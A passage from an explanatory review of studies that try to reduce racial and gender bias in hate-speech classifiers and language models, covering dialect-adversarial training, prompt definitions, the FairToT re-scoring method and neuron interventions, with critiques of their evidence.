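At first they balanced only the number of tweets in each dialect. The adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect fell from 83 percent to mostly below 35 percent, but the gap between the dialects' error rates hardly changed. Before the remedy, the classifier wrongly labeled tweets abusive 8.9 percent of the time in African American English and 4.5 percent in white-aligned English. Afterwards the rates were 8.7 and 3.8 percent with the first method, and 8.9 and 4.4 percent with the second. The encoder may still have carried information about dialect that this adversary couldn't detect.

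The methods had more effect once both dialects also had the same mixture of labels in the training set:

| False positive rate | Abusive, AAE | Abusive, white-aligned | Hateful, AAE | Hateful, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Alternating training | 8.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Gradient negation | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The gap for "abusive" narrowed from 5.8 points to 3.9 or 2.7. But wrong uses of "hateful" more than doubled for AAE tweets, so some tweets may have moved from "abusive" to the more serious label "hateful". This would explain why the improvement disappeared when Iftimie and Zinn merged the two labels.

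The experiment suggests that the mix of labels matters more than whether the network can recognise a dialect. It can't show whether the labels were right, because the researchers measured errors against the same raters' judgements. Having different raters label the data would test that more directly.

### Giving a language model a definition

In the test by Wang and Song described earlier, HateCheck's definition of hate speech brought no clear improvement for women in the three models that had missed hate against them more often: Hy4 Preview, DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. A definition should make a model more consistent if it judges groups differently because it lacks one. DeepSeek Flash's excess of missed hate against women fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points, a change that could be due to chance, and GLM-5.3-Flash's barely moved, from 1.6 to 1.5.

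The models could quote the definition and still apply it unevenly. DeepSeek classified a threat to murder "that woman" as violence against an individual, but called the same threat hate speech when it targeted any of the six other groups. By contrast, Hy4 missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, because it followed the definition, which didn't list immigrants.

These results make it less likely that vague instructions are the main cause of the gap for women. They provide little evidence about race, since none of the four models clearly missed more hate against Black people to begin with. Adding a rule can also shift every score together, as it did when Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs were acceptable.

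### FairToT and the instruction to score equally

Ren, Luo and colleagues (January 2026), in *When to Invoke*, go further and ask the model for equal scores. Their method, FairToT, looks for sentences that a model scores unequally and has the model score them again, without retraining.

#### Finding unequal scores

FairToT first measures how much the group term matters:

1. It replaces the group in a sentence with a blank, and the model estimates the probability *p*₀ that the template is hateful.
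2. It fills the blank with each group *k* in turn and gets a probability *pₖ*.
3. It calculates the group's sensitivity, *sₖ* = *pₖ* − *p*₀.
4. The sentence-level measure *V* is the variance of *sₖ* across the groups.
5. For each group, it also calculates the variance of *sₖ* across all the sentences. The average over the groups is the group-level measure *E*.

It then combines the two measures into a risk:

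*R* = 0.5 × min(*V*, 0.25)/0.25 + 0.5 × *E*

If *R* is 0.35 or more, FairToT sends the second prompt.

Subtracting the blank's score, *p*₀, from every score doesn't change their variance, so *V* doesn't measure whether naming a group raises the score. The cap of 0.25 also has no effect, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 never exceeds 0.25.

#### Scoring again

The second prompt gives the model all the versions of the sentence and three steps to follow. The model first checks that the versions differ only in the group named. It then judges how harmful the message is, ignoring the group. Finally, it assigns the versions probabilities that differ by no more than 0.02.

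In the paper's main example, a model scores a sentence 0.88 when the target is Black, 0.69 when the target is white and 0.82 when the target is an immigrant. After the second prompt, the scores are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73, and their variance falls by 99 percent, from 0.0063 to 0.00007.

Ren and colleagues found similar drops on three collections of posts and statements, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, both now several generations old. On Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets from US extremist groups, GPT-3.5's average sentence-level variance fell from 0.11–0.12 to about 0.0001 or less. The group-level measure also fell in 41 of 42 comparisons.

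#### Obedience or better judgement

The model is prompted to make the scores nearly equal, so nearly equal scores show that it followed the instruction. The remaining differences also come from the prompt, which requires the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in a repeating order to avoid identical numbers. With four groups, these offsets alone produce a variance of 0.000069, the same variance that remains in the paper's worked calculation.

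FairToT's three stages of reasoning seem to contribute little. When Ren and colleagues removed them, GPT-3.5's variance on Latent Hatred rose only to 0.00019, still hundreds of times lower than without FairToT.

The study can't show whether the new scores are better, because all the test items were hateful and it didn't measure accuracy. A model that gave every sentence 0.10 would have a perfect sentence-level result and miss all the hate. The correction could also weaken moderation in the main example. A platform with a removal threshold of 0.75 would have removed the versions about Black people and immigrants before the correction, but none of the three versions after it.

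Equal scores can also be the wrong goal. One of the paper's test sentences is "come together white people or perish", which reads as a white nationalist appeal. The model scored it 0.05 but scored the version addressed to Black people 0.87. A better model would raise the first score and might lower the second, without necessarily making them equal.

The published figures also don't show that FairToT corrects the right sentences. In the main example, *V* adds only about 0.01 to the risk. GPT-3.5's highest reported value of *E*, the group-level part, was 0.24 before correction. That would add 0.12, leaving the total far below the 0.35 needed to trigger a correction. The paper's appendix calculates *E* differently and gets 0.86, which would add 0.43. Every sentence would then trigger a correction, including one with identical scores for all groups.

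A fairer test would include harmless sentences in which only the race term changes, as well as pairs such as "Black power" and "white power", with human labels for each version. It would also leave out the instruction to give equal scores. If the model then gave the harmless versions similar scores and still scored the two slogans differently, its judgement would have improved.

### Changing the neurons linked to race

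Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for the parts of three small open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) that respond to race. Their paper, *Tracing the Latent Threads*, first appeared in January as *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias*.

They first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify which group a text was about from a model's internal activity. On ToxiGen, the probe was right 75 to 78 percent of the time for five groups. They then searched the model's last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe's pattern for a group. To interpret each neuron, they checked which words it made the model more likely to produce.

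Some neurons matched plain group names, and others matched countries, languages or surnames. One Qwen neuron linked to Black people was also linked to "racist", "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". This is consistent with models associating race terms with the arguments they often appear in, but it doesn't show that the association raises a toxicity score.

In an intervention unrelated to toxicity, Hu and colleagues asked the models to guess a patient's race from clinical notes that gave only indirect clues, such as the patient's language. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made the same kind of mistake 27 times. Mistral's most common mistake was classifying white patients as Black, which it did 16 times.

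For these mistakes, the researchers reversed the effect of the neurons linked to the wrong answer and amplified it to five times its usual strength. Doing this to neurons linked to explicit race words eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models. Qwen then gave the right answer every time, Llama about 80 percent of the time and Mistral 75 percent. Changing neurons linked to indirect clues had less effect and left some of the original mistakes. At twenty times the usual strength, 63 percent of Qwen's answers were unusable.

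The neurons clearly influence the answer, but the success rates overstate how well the correction works. The models had three options, and when they made these common mistakes, the right answer was always "White". Suppressing "Asian" therefore left only two choices, whatever had caused the mistake. The reported results also cover only notes the models had got wrong, so they don't show how many correct "Asian" answers the same change would make wrong.

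Hu and colleagues conclude that information about race is spread across many neurons and that changing a few of them can't fully control bias. To apply their method to moderation, researchers would have to make the same change while a model scores "my Black neighbour" and "my white neighbour", and check that the model still recognises racist abuse.

### Explanations and their tests

The interventions have tested some explanations much more directly than others:

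| Explanation | Intervention | Result | Not tested by these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven training data | Balancing comments, or strengthening the link between identity words and hate | Error rates mostly moved in the expected direction, but a gap remained | Balancing each race term separately in a current model |
| Learned associations with particular words | Penalising unequal scores | The gap almost vanished for listed terms but not for others | Where the associations came from |
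| Raters' biased labels | Hiding dialect and balancing the labels across dialects | The gap for "abusive" narrowed, but wrong uses of "hateful" increased | Whether labels from the targeted group make scores for race terms more equal |
| White as the unstated default | None | None | Training on text that names everyone's race equally often |
| No single standard for all groups | Adding a definition | No clear improvement for women, and one model got worse for immigrants | Whether a definition narrows a gap between Black and white targets |
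| No single standard for all groups | Telling the model to give equal scores | Scores became almost equal | Whether the new scores are more accurate |
| Race-linked neurons | Reversing their effect | Most of the selected wrong guesses about patients' race became right | Any effect on toxicity scores |
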